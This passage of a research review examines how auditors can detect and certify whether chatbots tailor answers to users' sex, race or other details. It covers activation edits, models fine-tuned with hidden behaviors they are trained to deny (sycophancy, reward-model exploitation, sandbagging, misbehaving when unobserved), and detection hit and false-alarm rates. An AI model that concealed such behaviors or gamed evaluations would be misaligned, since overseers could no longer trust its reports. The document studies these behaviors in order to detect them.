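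The results for Qwen3 8B are better evidence. Exact removal of the race direction lowered the share of race-associated movies by about 6 percentage points when the other cue was age, and by about 2 when it was gender. Random edits of the same size slightly raised the share in both cases. At strength 1, the edited models still recommended 76% to 89% of the movies they had recommended before the edit, compared with 39% to 59% at strength 5.

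Yan and colleagues report that ablation usually worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics. Their claim holds for the distance between plot summaries, where ablation did at least as well in 16 of 18 settings. But they note that any edit that changes the answer increases the distances they measured, so this comparison favors whichever method changes the answer more. Measured by the share of associated movies, the instruction did better than ablation in four of the six settings for Llama, but ablation was clearly better for Qwen3's race-associated movies.

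### Hiring bias that appeared with realistic detail

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a similar edit on models that screen résumés. Their study is about third-person fairness, since the person affected is an applicant rather than the user, but the method would work the same way for a user's profile.

Researchers gave models résumés that were identical except for names typical of Black or White men and women, along with one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were below 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models. When the prompt also gave the company's name, location and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of applicants, the gaps rose to as much as 12 points, consistently favoring Black applicants over White ones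 and women over men. Removing the diversity-related passages from Meta's culture description made little difference.

Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the applicant's identity changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case, the model described the same government and military experience as transferable when it accepted a Black woman and as a drawback when it rejected a White man.

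For the open-weight models, Karvonen and Marks found race and gender directions in a separate set of synthetic prompts. At every layer and token, they then moved the component along each direction to the midpoint between the groups:

*h′* = *h* − (*v* · *h* − *m*)*v*,

where *m* is the midpoint. This reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all of them. They had first tried setting the components to zero, but two Gemma 3 models then stopped giving valid answers.

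The edit also reduced the gap between applicants when the résumé gave no name and the only cue to race was membership in a college's alumni network. Models had favored applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. These colleges differ in more than race, but the edit was learned from explicit racial cues, so its effect here suggests that explicit cues and college affiliation influence the decision through a shared representation. The paper doesn't describe a comparison with random directions, which would have strengthened this inference.

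The edit had side effects in some models. Gemma 3 12B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 3.7 points, while Mistral's fell by only 0.1. With realistic prompts, Gemma 3 12B also recommended interviews for 67.0% of applicants after the edit, up 13.5 points from 53.5%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But closing a 12-point racial gap by raising White applicants to the rate for Black applicants would add only 6 points to the average, and closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would add at most another 6. The edit therefore seems to have made the model more lenient in general, which an auditor would miss by checking only the gap between groups.

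### Steering can open a route the model doesn't use

If steering along a direction changes an answer, that direction can affect the answer, but the model may not use it when nobody is steering. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls what steering identifies a "control handle", which is not necessarily the variable the model itself computes with.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White applicants. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names, and its two decisions differed in only 22 pairs. Its activations still differed between the groups. When the researchers added 40 times the average difference to the activations at layers 18 to 24, the model rejected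 nearly all of the 32 previously approved White applicants they tested.

The average difference was about 1% of the size of the activations, so multiplying it by 40 produced a change about 40% as large as the activations. No real name changes the activations that much, so the approval rates without steering are better evidence of how the model treats applicants than its response to steering.

Tripathy and Buckmann also steered with directions calculated from pairs of names of the same race, which flipped far fewer decisions. This control is weaker than it seems because the differences between same-race names were much smaller, so multiplying them by the same number produced a smaller steering vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering made the output incoherent, and the two permitted answers together received less than half the probability.

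The results show that the model keeps information about race that could affect its decisions under other conditions. This matters to a lender who plans to retrain the model, but it isn't evidence that the model discriminated against anyone in the 1,500 pairs.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, propose testing only with values that occur on real inputs. The auditor copies the component from the woman's run into the man's and calculates

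share reproduced = (change in his figure) / (natural gap between their figures).

If the natural gap is $7,000 and the copy lowers his figure by $2,100, the component reproduces 30% of the gap. The auditor can also copy his value into her run to see how much of the gap disappears.

Che and Li applied these tests to a published feature that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar people, films and places in Gemma 2 2B. Steering strongly along this feature makes the model decline nearly every question about unfamiliar ones. But when they set the feature to values from real questions, the model declined barely more often than before. A separate direction for refusing requests did have an effect at its natural values, so the test could detect effects of this kind.

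Even a small edit can mislead if it combines activations in a way that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a tiny network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is above zero. On natural inputs, the third unit is always zero. For one of the two class B inputs, adding the average difference between the classes turns on only the third unit and changes the classification to A. An auditor would see the expected result, but a unit that plays no part in normal classification caused it.

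Grant and colleagues found that common editing methods also produce unnatural activations in real language models. This is harmless if the unnatural part doesn't affect later layers, but there is no general test for that yet. An auditor can at least report how far the edited activations are from natural ones.

### Why an ablation may change nothing

If removing a direction leaves the salary figure unchanged, the model may not use the user's sex, or the auditor may have removed the wrong thing. In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), a study of whether models act on what a writer wants from a reply, steering failed at the layer where a probe was most accurate. Steering worked when the researchers used the probe's weights as the direction and moved to a later layer. They changed both at once, so it isn't clear which mattered.

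Holmov and colleagues found that the choice of direction can greatly affect how often an edit changes the model's answers. They edited Llama 3.1 8B's internal state to change its multiple-choice answers about the user, for example from "male" to "female". Directions computed as average differences between raw activations changed 21% of the answers, compared with 13% for random directions. Directions found with their trained maps changed 78%. An auditor who had tested only the directions from raw activations would have concluded that this part of the model's internal state had little influence.

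The stronger edit was also less precise than a swap in the prompt. It changed 37% of the answers about characteristics it wasn't meant to affect, so an edit from "male" to "female" might also change the income the model assumes. The main outcome was the model's answers about the user, not its advice. But Holmov and colleagues also showed that changing the intent the model attributes to the user can change whether it refuses a harmful request.

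Removing an internal signal can miss a dependence completely if a second signal has the same effect, just as leave-one-out scores can miss one when the prompt contains a second cue. Suppose the woman's name and pronouns each produce a signal that is enough to lower the figure by the full $7,000. Removing one signal then leaves her figure unchanged, but copying one into the man's run lowers his by $7,000. If the figure drops only when both signals are present, removing one raises her figure, while copying one into his run does nothing. An auditor should therefore test both removing and copying. When Che and Li tested a direction for familiarity in Llama 3.1 8B, copying it had a strong effect and removing it a weak one, as one would expect if other parts of the model carried the same information.

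Other parts of the model can also offset an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another increased its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this compensation imperfect and noisy. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much of it comes from how the model normally works, not from a special response to the ablation. In models judging whether statements were true, the paper found components that always push against the main signal, in proportion to its strength. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, so the output changes less than the signal's own contribution would suggest.

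Even with this kind of offset, removing a signal correctly measures its effect on the user's answer, which is what an audit of dependence needs. If a signal lowers the woman's figure by $9,000 and later components add back $2,000, she receives $7,000 less, and removing the signal would restore that $7,000. The result does understate how much the signal itself contributes.

### What an auditor could claim

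A well-run internal edit supports a claim such as "On these 500 prompts, giving the gender component its usual value for men raised the figures recommended to women by $2,100 on average, while random edits of the same size changed them by $100." The auditor also has to name the model version, the layers and tokens edited, and the direction, because *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a direction found for one task or model may not work for another.

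The auditor has to run a swap test first, because it shows whether the unedited model gives different users different answers. If the swap gap is $7,000, the edit in the example would account for 30% of it. The remaining 70% may depend on wording, another direction or an interaction between them. If the swap test finds no gap, a successful edit shows only that the model could tailor its answers under other conditions. If the edit has no effect, the auditor can say that this component made no detectable difference, but not that the answer is independent of the user's sex.

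The main practical obstacle is access, because the auditor has to change activations while the model runs, and saved activations aren't enough. Tests on open-weight models take little computing time, and Yan and colleagues needed about 75 hours on a single graphics processor. For a commercial chatbot, the developer would have to run the tests or let an auditor run them on its systems.

Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require companies to show that adding demographic differences to a model's activations doesn't systematically change its decisions. Such a rule would need to limit the size of the edits and require random edits for comparison. Otherwise, a model that treats everyone alike could fail because a large enough edit disrupts it.

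## Trials on models with a known hidden behavior

When an audit of an ordinary chatbot finds no tailoring, either the chatbot is neutral or the method missed something, and nobody can look up which is true. Researchers therefore train models to have a specific hidden behavior and test which methods find it. A method's hit rate is the share of these models in which it finds the behavior. Its false-alarm rate is the share of models without the behavior in which it reports one anyway. Both rates matter because a method that reported the behavior in every model would have a perfect hit rate.

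### Planting a behavior and hiding it

Most planted behaviors come from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new texts. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviors. Half of the models learned from 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behavior. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents that described the behavior, such as accounts of fictional tests in which the model had shown it.

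Many of these models readily confessed to their hidden behavior when asked. The researchers therefore collected prompts that had produced confessions, rewrote the answers without the confessions, and trained the models on the results. A stronger version of this training also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

Several of the behaviors concern the user. "Defer-To-Users" models agree with users who are wrong, which is sycophantic tailoring. "Contextual Optimism" models give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else.

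The model also has to show the planted behavior, or a method that correctly finds nothing will be counted as having missed it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) therefore selected AuditBench models by how clearly each showed its behavior compared with the original model. They tested their method on seven of the smaller ones, built on Qwen3 14B. In Sheshadri and colleagues' own tests, all 56 Llama versions showed their planted behavior more strongly than the original model did.

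### A model that assumes its user's sex

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) ran the published trial closest to an audit for hidden tailoring, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 2 9B to answer as if every user were a woman and another as if every user were a man. The training data contained 500 questions whose best answer depends on the user's sex. When a user asked about daily iron intake, for example, the first copy learned to recommend 18 milligrams and the second 8. They also trained both copies to deny knowing the user's sex.

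The auditor, a smaller model called Gemma 3 4B, received one question and answer, plus the output of one detection method, and guessed whether the audited model assumed the user was a woman or a man. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the results for questions directly about the user's sex.

| Information beyond the question and answer | Access | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
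| None | Black-box | 50% |
| More random sampling | Black-box | 60% |
| Many examples of secrets being revealed | Black-box | 56% |
| Text the model continued from a prepared opening | Black-box | 95% |
| Text the model wrote in the user's role | Black-box | 98% |
| Answers written with noise added to the activations | White-box | 57% |
| Words closest to the activations | White-box | 58% |
| Likely next words at a middle layer ("logit lens") | White-box | 66% |
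| Features active inside the model, as words | White-box | 61% |
| The same kind of features, as descriptions | White-box | 87% |

The two best methods needed no access to the model's internal state. Both take the model out of its usual role of answering a question, and they probably worked because the training to deny the behavior mostly affected that role. Their success depended heavily on wording. In preliminary tests, ten prepared openings gave success rates from 45% to 88%, and the researchers used the best one. They could choose it because they knew the right answers, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know.

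The white-box methods did about as well on ordinary questions about health and daily life, where the answers alone revealed almost nothing. On these questions, descriptions of active features raised the share of correct guesses from 52% to 85%. Similar descriptions taken from the original Gemma model gave 50%, so the information came from the planted assumption.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a model to answer questions about another model's activations. Choi and colleagues had done this for facts about users, but the newer work trained on a much wider range of tasks. This newer white-box method beat all the earlier ones on the user-sex models and at least matched the best black-box method. The researchers warn that it often guesses wrongly and answers even when it has little information.

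All these percentages are shares of guesses. Cywiński and colleagues tested 1,000 responses, but these came from only one female and one male version of the model, so the results can't show how often the methods would work on other models with the same secret.

The planted assumption was also less stable than it first appeared. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) gave the models new tasks in which the user's sex mattered indirectly, such as translating a sentence into a language with gendered verb forms. The version meant to assume that the user was a woman treated the user as a man in 23% of cases.

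### Why a swap test would measure something else

In these models, the assumption about the user is stored in the weights, so nothing in the prompt has to suggest that the user is a woman. If the version that treats every user as a woman recommends 18 milligrams of iron to everyone, changing "I am a man" to "I am a woman" in a swap test makes no difference. The test correctly shows that the answer doesn't depend on the user's sex. The answer is wrong for men because the model doesn't adjust it for them.

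To measure the effect of the built-in assumption, an auditor would have to keep the prompt the same and compare the female version with the male version or with the original Gemma. Changing the prompt would only show whether a stated sex can override the assumption.

The trial therefore tests whether a method can reveal a fixed belief that a model denies having. An audit for tailoring must instead find out whether the model detects cues about each user and changes its answers accordingly. A method that does well in the trial could still do badly in such an audit, because a fixed belief affects every conversation in the same direction, while a cue such as a name may produce only a weak signal in some conversations.

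AuditBench's Contextual Optimism models are a better match because their behavior depends on the prompt. A swap test would probably expose them quickly if the auditor thought to change the user's employer, but few auditors would. A saved profile that contains dozens of details poses the same problem.

### Human teams and automated auditors

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models and to conceal that it did so. This is a kind of sycophancy toward the model that scores the answers instead of toward the user. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they had human teams audit the model without knowing its hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found it. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The trial can't provide a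 false-alarm rate because it didn't include a model without a hidden objective.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can repeat an audit as often as needed. The agent chats with a model, uses one additional tool, and then lists ten guesses about the hidden behavior. The audit succeeds if any guess is right. The agent ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

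| Additional tool | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain text continuation, with a helper model writing many inputs | 58.0% |
| Writing in the user's role, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a prepared opening, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

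The success rate with the five white-box tools averaged about 36%, the same as with no additional tool, but results differed greatly between behaviors. In one group of models, a tool that lists active features raised the success rate for a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16.

The choice of tool mattered even more for the behaviors that concern the user. The agent rarely found Contextual Optimism by chatting, and no white-box tool helped. But when the models wrote in the user's role with a helper, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. This clue let the agent succeed in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with the milder training against confession. Summaries of test conversations raised successes on Defer-To-Users from 17 to 41 out of 64, although they lowered the overall success rate.

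How the researchers planted the behavior also affected the results. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models that learned the behavior from documents and had the milder training against confession. For models that learned it from conversations and had the tougher training, the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool overall, text continuation with a helper, succeeded about 85% of the time on models trained on documents but only about 31% on those trained on conversations. This tool has the model continue plain text, which is also how the document-trained models learned the behavior, so some of the tool's success may reflect how the researchers built the models.

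If the hit rate is 22.2%, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has no hidden behavior. Suppose half of all models have a hidden behavior and the auditor never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing then lowers the probability of a hidden behavior from 50% to 44%. With a hit rate of 58%, it falls from 50% to 30%.

### The missing false alarms

Neither main trial gives a usable false-alarm rate. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor that the model knew the user's sex, and didn't allow "neither" as an answer. When they ran the white-box methods on the original Gemma, the auditor still had to name a sex, so it was right about half the time and could never say that there was no secret. AuditBench's agent also has to list ten behaviors for every model, and the nine or more wrong guesses don't count against it.

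Other evidence suggests that false alarms are common. Cooney and colleagues asked the original Llama 3.3 70B about four of AuditBench's planted behaviors, none of which it had been trained to have, and 17.5% to 20% of its answers were false confessions. The rate for two newer Qwen models was at most 2.5%. A confession from an AuditBench model may therefore come from a tendency of the Llama model it was built on.

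Methods that encourage a model to confess can make this worse. Steering toward honesty often led AuditBench models to report faults they didn't have, and the agent then spent time on false leads. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with planted behaviors to train a small addition to a model's weights, meant to make the model describe its own hidden behavior. The AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with this addition, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues have since retrained some of their models because of an error in the training data, so the 59% may not be comparable with the table above.

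Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high false-alarm rate. Models that had learned to underperform on tests described this behavior in 33.0% of their responses, but models with other planted behaviors also described it in 15.8% of theirs. A single such report therefore only about doubles the odds that a model has learned to underperform.

Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave, for example by ignoring flaws in the user's reasoning, only when the prompt suggested that nobody was checking the answers. For each one, they also trained a control model without the hidden behavior. Ten black-box attacks, including the two types that had worked well on the user-sex models, produced the misbehavior about equally often in these models and in their controls. Without the controls, each example of misbehavior might have been taken as evidence that an attack had found the hidden behavior.

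Their own method compares how easily two models learn the suspected behavior. The auditor fine-tunes both on open examples of it but lets only a small share of the weights change, usually 3% to 10%. A model that already has the behavior in some situations learns it faster, and in all five pairs the planted model learned it faster than its control. An auditor could try this with examples of lower salary figures for women, but no one appears to have tested the method on tailoring. The auditor must also already suspect a particular behavior.

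### How far the results carry over

Planted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones, because fine-tuning on one narrow behavior can leave clear traces in the activations. Cywiński and colleagues saw this in an early version of their work, where white-box methods looked unrealistically good at finding a secret word in another set of models until the team mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data. A natural tendency to give women lower salary figures could come from millions of ordinary texts and leave no such trace.

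Planted behaviors can also be harder to detect than simpler test cases suggest. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the user-sex models on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters and added other models that lie about themselves. They asked the user-sex models about the user's sex, which the models falsely deny knowing, and about details such as age and hair color, which they really don't know. A good detector has to tell the two denials apart. The researchers measured this by balanced accuracy,

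(hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2,

which is 0.5 for guessing.

Two earlier detectors, a probe and a classifier based on output probabilities, each scored 0.85 when a prompt told the same Qwen models to lie. They scored 0.52 and 0.50 on the models trained to lie. A new probe's score fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A judge model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but this score is inflated because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

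Model size is another limit. The user-sex models have 9 or 27 billion parameters and the main AuditBench models have 70 billion, and commercial chatbots may hide a behavior in other ways. Stronger automated auditors might also find hidden behaviors more often on AuditBench than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

### A trial for certifying that answers are not tailored

No published trial has tested whether an auditor can correctly conclude that a model does not tailor its answers to the user. Such a trial would need models that change their answers by several known amounts in response to cues about the user. Some might lower salary figures for women by $500 and others by $7,000, based on names, saved profiles or writing style. The builders would have to plant each effect in several ways, because AuditBench's results varied so much with the training method, and confirm it with swap tests.

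Each of these models would need a clean counterpart, trained the same way but without the tailoring. Other control models should have harmless tailoring, such as suggesting meatless recipes to a vegetarian, to check that auditors don't report every use of personal details as a fault. The auditors shouldn't know which models are which, what kind of detail matters or how many models are clean. They would have to commit in advance to a rule for clearing a model.

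A trial would also need at least 59 independent tailoring models, with no mistakes by the auditors, to show with 95% confidence that auditors wrongly clear fewer than 5% of such models, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. AuditBench's 56 models wouldn't be enough even if they all tailored their answers, since they contain only 14 different behaviors. A separate team should also train some models specifically to evade the detection methods. Otherwise, the result would be weak evidence about a developer with a reason to hide tailoring.

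## What it would take to certify that answers are not personalized

Most of the audits described so far look for differences in the answers given to different users and report whether they found any. A company that wants to certify that its chatbot's answers are not personalized has to start instead from the assumption that they depend on the user, then show, with a stated error rate, that the dependence is smaller than some limit.

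### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An audit that finds no significant difference between users may simply have been too small or too noisy to detect one.

On 919 medical questions, Yang and colleagues found that swapping the patient's sex changed 0.8 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, a difference that was not significant. Their test did not put an upper limit on the difference. If the changes from swapping and from paraphrasing are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points. With 95% confidence, the auditor can then rule out only an excess above 3.5 points, so the data are consistent with the swap changing three more answers in every 100 than paraphrasing does.

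Treating a null result as a certificate would also reward careless audits, because a company could improve its chance of a clean result by testing less. Suppose that a woman's profile lowers a chatbot's salary recommendations by $1,000 on average, and that the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of $3,000. An audit with 20 pairs would find no significant difference about 70% of the time, while an audit with 400 pairs would almost always find one.

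### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test, unlike an ordinary significance test, starts from the assumption that the effect of personal details is unacceptably large, and the data must show otherwise. The auditor first chooses a margin, which is the largest acceptable effect, and then runs the swap tests. The chatbot passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the average effect lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two tests, one against each limit, each with a 5% error rate. The true effect can't lie beyond both limits at once, so a chatbot whose effect exceeds the margin passes at most 5% of the time.

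The table applies this to the salary example with a margin of $500. In each row, the observed average gap is $200, and the differences within pairs again have a standard deviation of $3,000.

| Pairs tested | 90% interval for the gap | Significantly different from zero? | Certified below $500? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −$290 to $690 | No | No |
| 400 | −$50 to $450 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | $150 to $250 | Yes | Yes |

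The audit with 100 pairs supports no conclusion. The audit with 10,000 pairs shows that the chatbot favors one sex, but by less than the margin on average.

The margin depends on how much unequal treatment people are willing to accept, so statistics alone can't determine it. All four models in Born and colleagues' larger experiment would fail with a margin of $500, since the smallest gap was $1,594, but the model with that gap could pass with a margin of $2,000. The auditor therefore has to fix the margin before seeing the results and publish it with them.

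A certificate for an average gap also leaves out effects that cancel, so the auditor should limit how often individual answers change as well.

### How many prompts it takes

Suppose that an auditor draws 300 yes/no questions at random, asks each one with a man's profile and with a woman's, and finds that no answer changes. If the swap changed a share *f* of all such answers, the probability of seeing no flip in 300 independent pairs would be

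(1 − *f*)³⁰⁰.

If the true flip rate *f* were 1%, the probability of seeing no flips in 300 pairs would be 4.9%. Seeing none therefore rules out flip rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, *n* pairs without a flip give an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 pairs.

The pairs have to be independent. If the auditor made the 300 pairs from 30 questions in ten wordings each, and all the wordings of a question always gave the same result, the audit would have only 30 independent pairs and the limit would be 9.5%.

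Few models would get through 300 questions without a flip, since harmless rewording also changes answers. A more realistic certificate limits how many *more* answers change after a swap than after a paraphrase. Suppose that both edits change 14% of answers, close to the rates Yang and colleagues found, and that the flips are independent. The auditor wants to show that swaps add less than 2 percentage points. The number of prompts needed is

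*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.86) / 0.02² ≈ 3,700.

The value 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided error rate of 5%, and 0.842 corresponds to a power of 80%, so a chatbot with no excess flips would pass 80% of the time. Each prompt needs three answers (original, swapped and paraphrased), which makes about 11,000 answers in total. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number of prompts to about 14,900.

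With 919 prompts, a chatbot would earn this certificate only about a third of the time even if swapping personal details had no added effect on its answers. Fewer prompts are needed if the two edits tend to change the answers to the same questions. A correlation of 0.5 between those changes would halve the number of prompts required.

Because flip rates ignore direction, the auditor also needs a second equivalence test on the signed average.

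### What the bound covers

A certificate for the salary example might read: "In this version of the model, for questions about jobs drawn at random from this list, changing the sex in the saved profile shifts the recommended salary by less than $500 on average, with 95% confidence." The claim applies only to that model version, that list of jobs and that profile detail, and it limits only the average change.

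The bound applies to the set of questions from which the auditor drew the sample. If the auditor picked convenient questions by hand, the calculation doesn't apply to any larger set. Even with a proper sample, a low average flip rate can hide a high rate on one topic. If a chatbot answered a million such questions a day with a flip rate of 1%, 10,000 answers a day would depend on the user's sex, and all of them could concern parental leave.

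The bound also covers only the details and cues that the auditor changed. A certificate based on names in the system prompt would provide little evidence about answers to users who state their age or race, because stating these details had far more effect in Weeber and colleagues' study. The bound no longer applies once the developer changes the model.

Testing combinations of details makes the audit much larger. Two sexes, six age bands, five ethnic groups and four levels of education give 32 comparisons if the auditor changes one detail at a time. But a model might treat older women differently without treating women or older people differently on average. To cover every combination, the auditor would have to compare 240 complete profiles, which form 28,680 pairs. With 300 questions per pair, the audit grows from 9,600 comparisons of answers to 8.6 million.

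The auditor can certify that every effect is below the margin only if the chatbot passes every comparison. The auditor doesn't have to correct the error rate for the number of comparisons, because a comparison with too large an effect still passes at most 5% of the time. But a neutral chatbot has many chances to fail by bad luck. If 32 independent comparisons each had a power of 80%, a neutral chatbot would pass all of them less than 0.1% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the auditor would need about 10,000 prompts for each comparison instead of 3,700.

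Drawing two complete profiles at random for each question requires less testing. If none of 300 such pairs produces a flip, the flip rate averaged over random pairs is below about 1%, however many details the profiles contain. But this result would provide almost no information about rare combinations, because a profile shared by one user in 1,000 would appear less than once, on average, in the whole audit.

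### A formal certificate for stereotypes

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, developed a certificate of this random-sampling kind. It limits the probability that a model's responses to matched prompts are biased:

1. The auditor takes a fixed pair of prompts that differ only in a demographic group. One set of prompts asks the model to complete a sentence about a profession, with either a man or a woman as the subject.
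2. The software draws a random prefix and puts the same prefix in front of both prompts.
3. The model responds to both, and a bias detector labels the pair of responses biased or unbiased.
4. After 50 repetitions, the software calculates a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of an unbiased pair. This interval comes from the exact probabilities of yes/no outcomes and is somewhat wider than necessary.

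Some prefixes were strings of 100 random tokens. Others were made by mixing and altering jailbreaks, which are texts written to get around a model's safety training. The researchers had edited these jailbreaks to encourage biased responses. The table shows results averaged over 250 sentences about professions.

| Model | Unbiased pairs with the original jailbreak | Bounds with random tokens | Bounds with mixed jailbreaks |
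|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 93% to 100% | 92% to 100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.9% | 92% to 100% | 80% to 96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 74.1% | 92% to 100% | 60% to 83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2% | 92% to 100% | 44% to 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.0% | 92% to 100% | 22% to 42% |

Sampling from a large set of inputs revealed biased responses from GPT-4 that a benchmark with one fixed jailbreak would have missed. The model almost never gave biased responses after the original jailbreak, but it did after some of the random variations.

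The certificates for good behavior are weak, however. Even when all 50 sampled pairs are unbiased, the lower bound on the share of unbiased pairs is only 93%. Raising it to 99% would take about 370 samples, all unbiased. Each certificate also covers only one pair of prompts, with varying prefixes. Since each has an error rate of up to 5%, about a dozen of the 250 certificates could be wrong.

The bounds also depend on the bias detector, which matched human judgments in 76% of cases for the sentences about professions. If a detector missed half of the biased pairs, a model that was biased 10% of the time would appear biased 5% of the time, and more samples would only narrow the bounds around the wrong figure. Chaudhary and colleagues note that several models often counted as unbiased because they refused to respond.

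These certificates bound stereotyping of people named in a prompt, not the dependence of answers on the user's personal details. But the method lets the auditor choose both the distribution of prompts and the detector. An auditor could replace the jailbreaks with randomly drawn questions and user profiles, and the detector with a rule that requires no judgment about bias, such as "the two salary figures differ by more than $500".

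### Keeping the details from the model

A developer could avoid much of this testing by withholding the user's personal details from the model. A model's output probabilities depend only on its weights and its input, so if the input is identical for two users, the probabilities are too, whatever the question. Unlike the bounds above, this guarantee doesn't depend on a sample.

The guarantee from deleting the saved profile applies only to details that can't reach the model in another way. The user's message stays the same, and its spelling, word choice and topic can all suggest age or sex. The guarantee therefore covers users who type exactly the same words, but not those who ask for the same thing in their own words.

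The same answer may also be wrong for some users. Recommended iron intake differs between women and men, so a chatbot that hasn't been told the user's sex has to give both figures, ask, or guess.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, tried to remove only the identity details that are irrelevant to the question. Their system finds statements of identity in the user's question and uses a language model to judge whether removing each one would change the information needed to answer. It deletes the irrelevant ones or replaces them with a neutral word, and the model answers the rewritten question. For example, the system deletes "As a high school student" from a question about which countries use the euro. An optional last step adapts the style of the answer to the user and checks that the meaning hasn't changed.

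The researchers tested 18 identities, such as "PhD", "Muslim" and "senior citizen", on four sets of questions and three models. They measured the average distance between a model's score for each identity and its mean score across all identities. Their method reduced this disparity by an average of 66.3%. For Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the disparity fell from 0.89 to 0.15 percentage points. The smallest reduction, 45%, was on the questions that tested whether models refuse harmful requests.

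Withholding the details was also more reliable than telling the model to ignore them. That instruction reduced the disparity on three of the four sets of questions but increased it by 11% on harmful requests. Rewriting the prompts hardly reduced accuracy. On TruthfulQA, Llama answered 80.5% of the rewritten questions correctly, compared with 80.3% when the prompts had never mentioned an identity.

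Some disparity remained, partly because the system sometimes misjudged which details were relevant. It deleted "woman" from a question about what a woman's short hair means, and it kept "full-time worker" in front of a question about whether Americans work longer hours. Human review found six errors in 500 rewritten questions (98.8% agreement). If the 500 were a random sample, the true error rate could be as high as about 2.4%.

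A disparity of zero wouldn't be enough to certify that answers are independent of identity, because the measure compares total scores. If stating that the user is a woman turned 5% of the answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, the total score would stay the same although 10% of the answers had changed. Zhang and colleagues also tested only objective questions and openly stated identities, leaving writing style, earlier conversation and expressed preferences to future research.

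Because the system rewrites each question, an auditor can swap the identity in the original question and compare the two rewritten versions character by character. If they are identical and the system skips the optional last step, the answers have the same probabilities, so the auditor doesn't need to sample any. If they differ, some information about the user has passed through the rewriting step.

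*COFT* (2026) intervenes later, by restricting how the model generates text. In tests on Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, it reduced measured bias by roughly 20% to 40% compared with the strongest alternative. As with rewriting, this reduction doesn't by itself set an upper limit on the remaining bias.

### From the model to the product

The model is only one part of the product that users talk to. Other software may retrieve saved memories, add hidden instructions, estimate the user's age or choose which of several models answers. Any of these steps can depend on who the user is. Even if the model gave identical answers to identical prompts, the product could still tailor its answers by building different prompts for different users.

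Research on search engines offers a way to test the whole product from outside. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), an extended version of a 2013 paper, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues set up accounts that differed in one feature, plus a control account that duplicated one of the others. To test gender, they used one male account, one "other" account and two female ones. Differences between the two female accounts had to be noise, for example from updates or experiments the company was running on its users. Only differences beyond that level counted as personalization.

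They also controlled for several other influences:

- All accounts sent the same query at the same moment, to the same data center and from neighboring internet addresses.
- The software used the normal web page, because the interfaces that search companies offer to programmers sometimes return different results.
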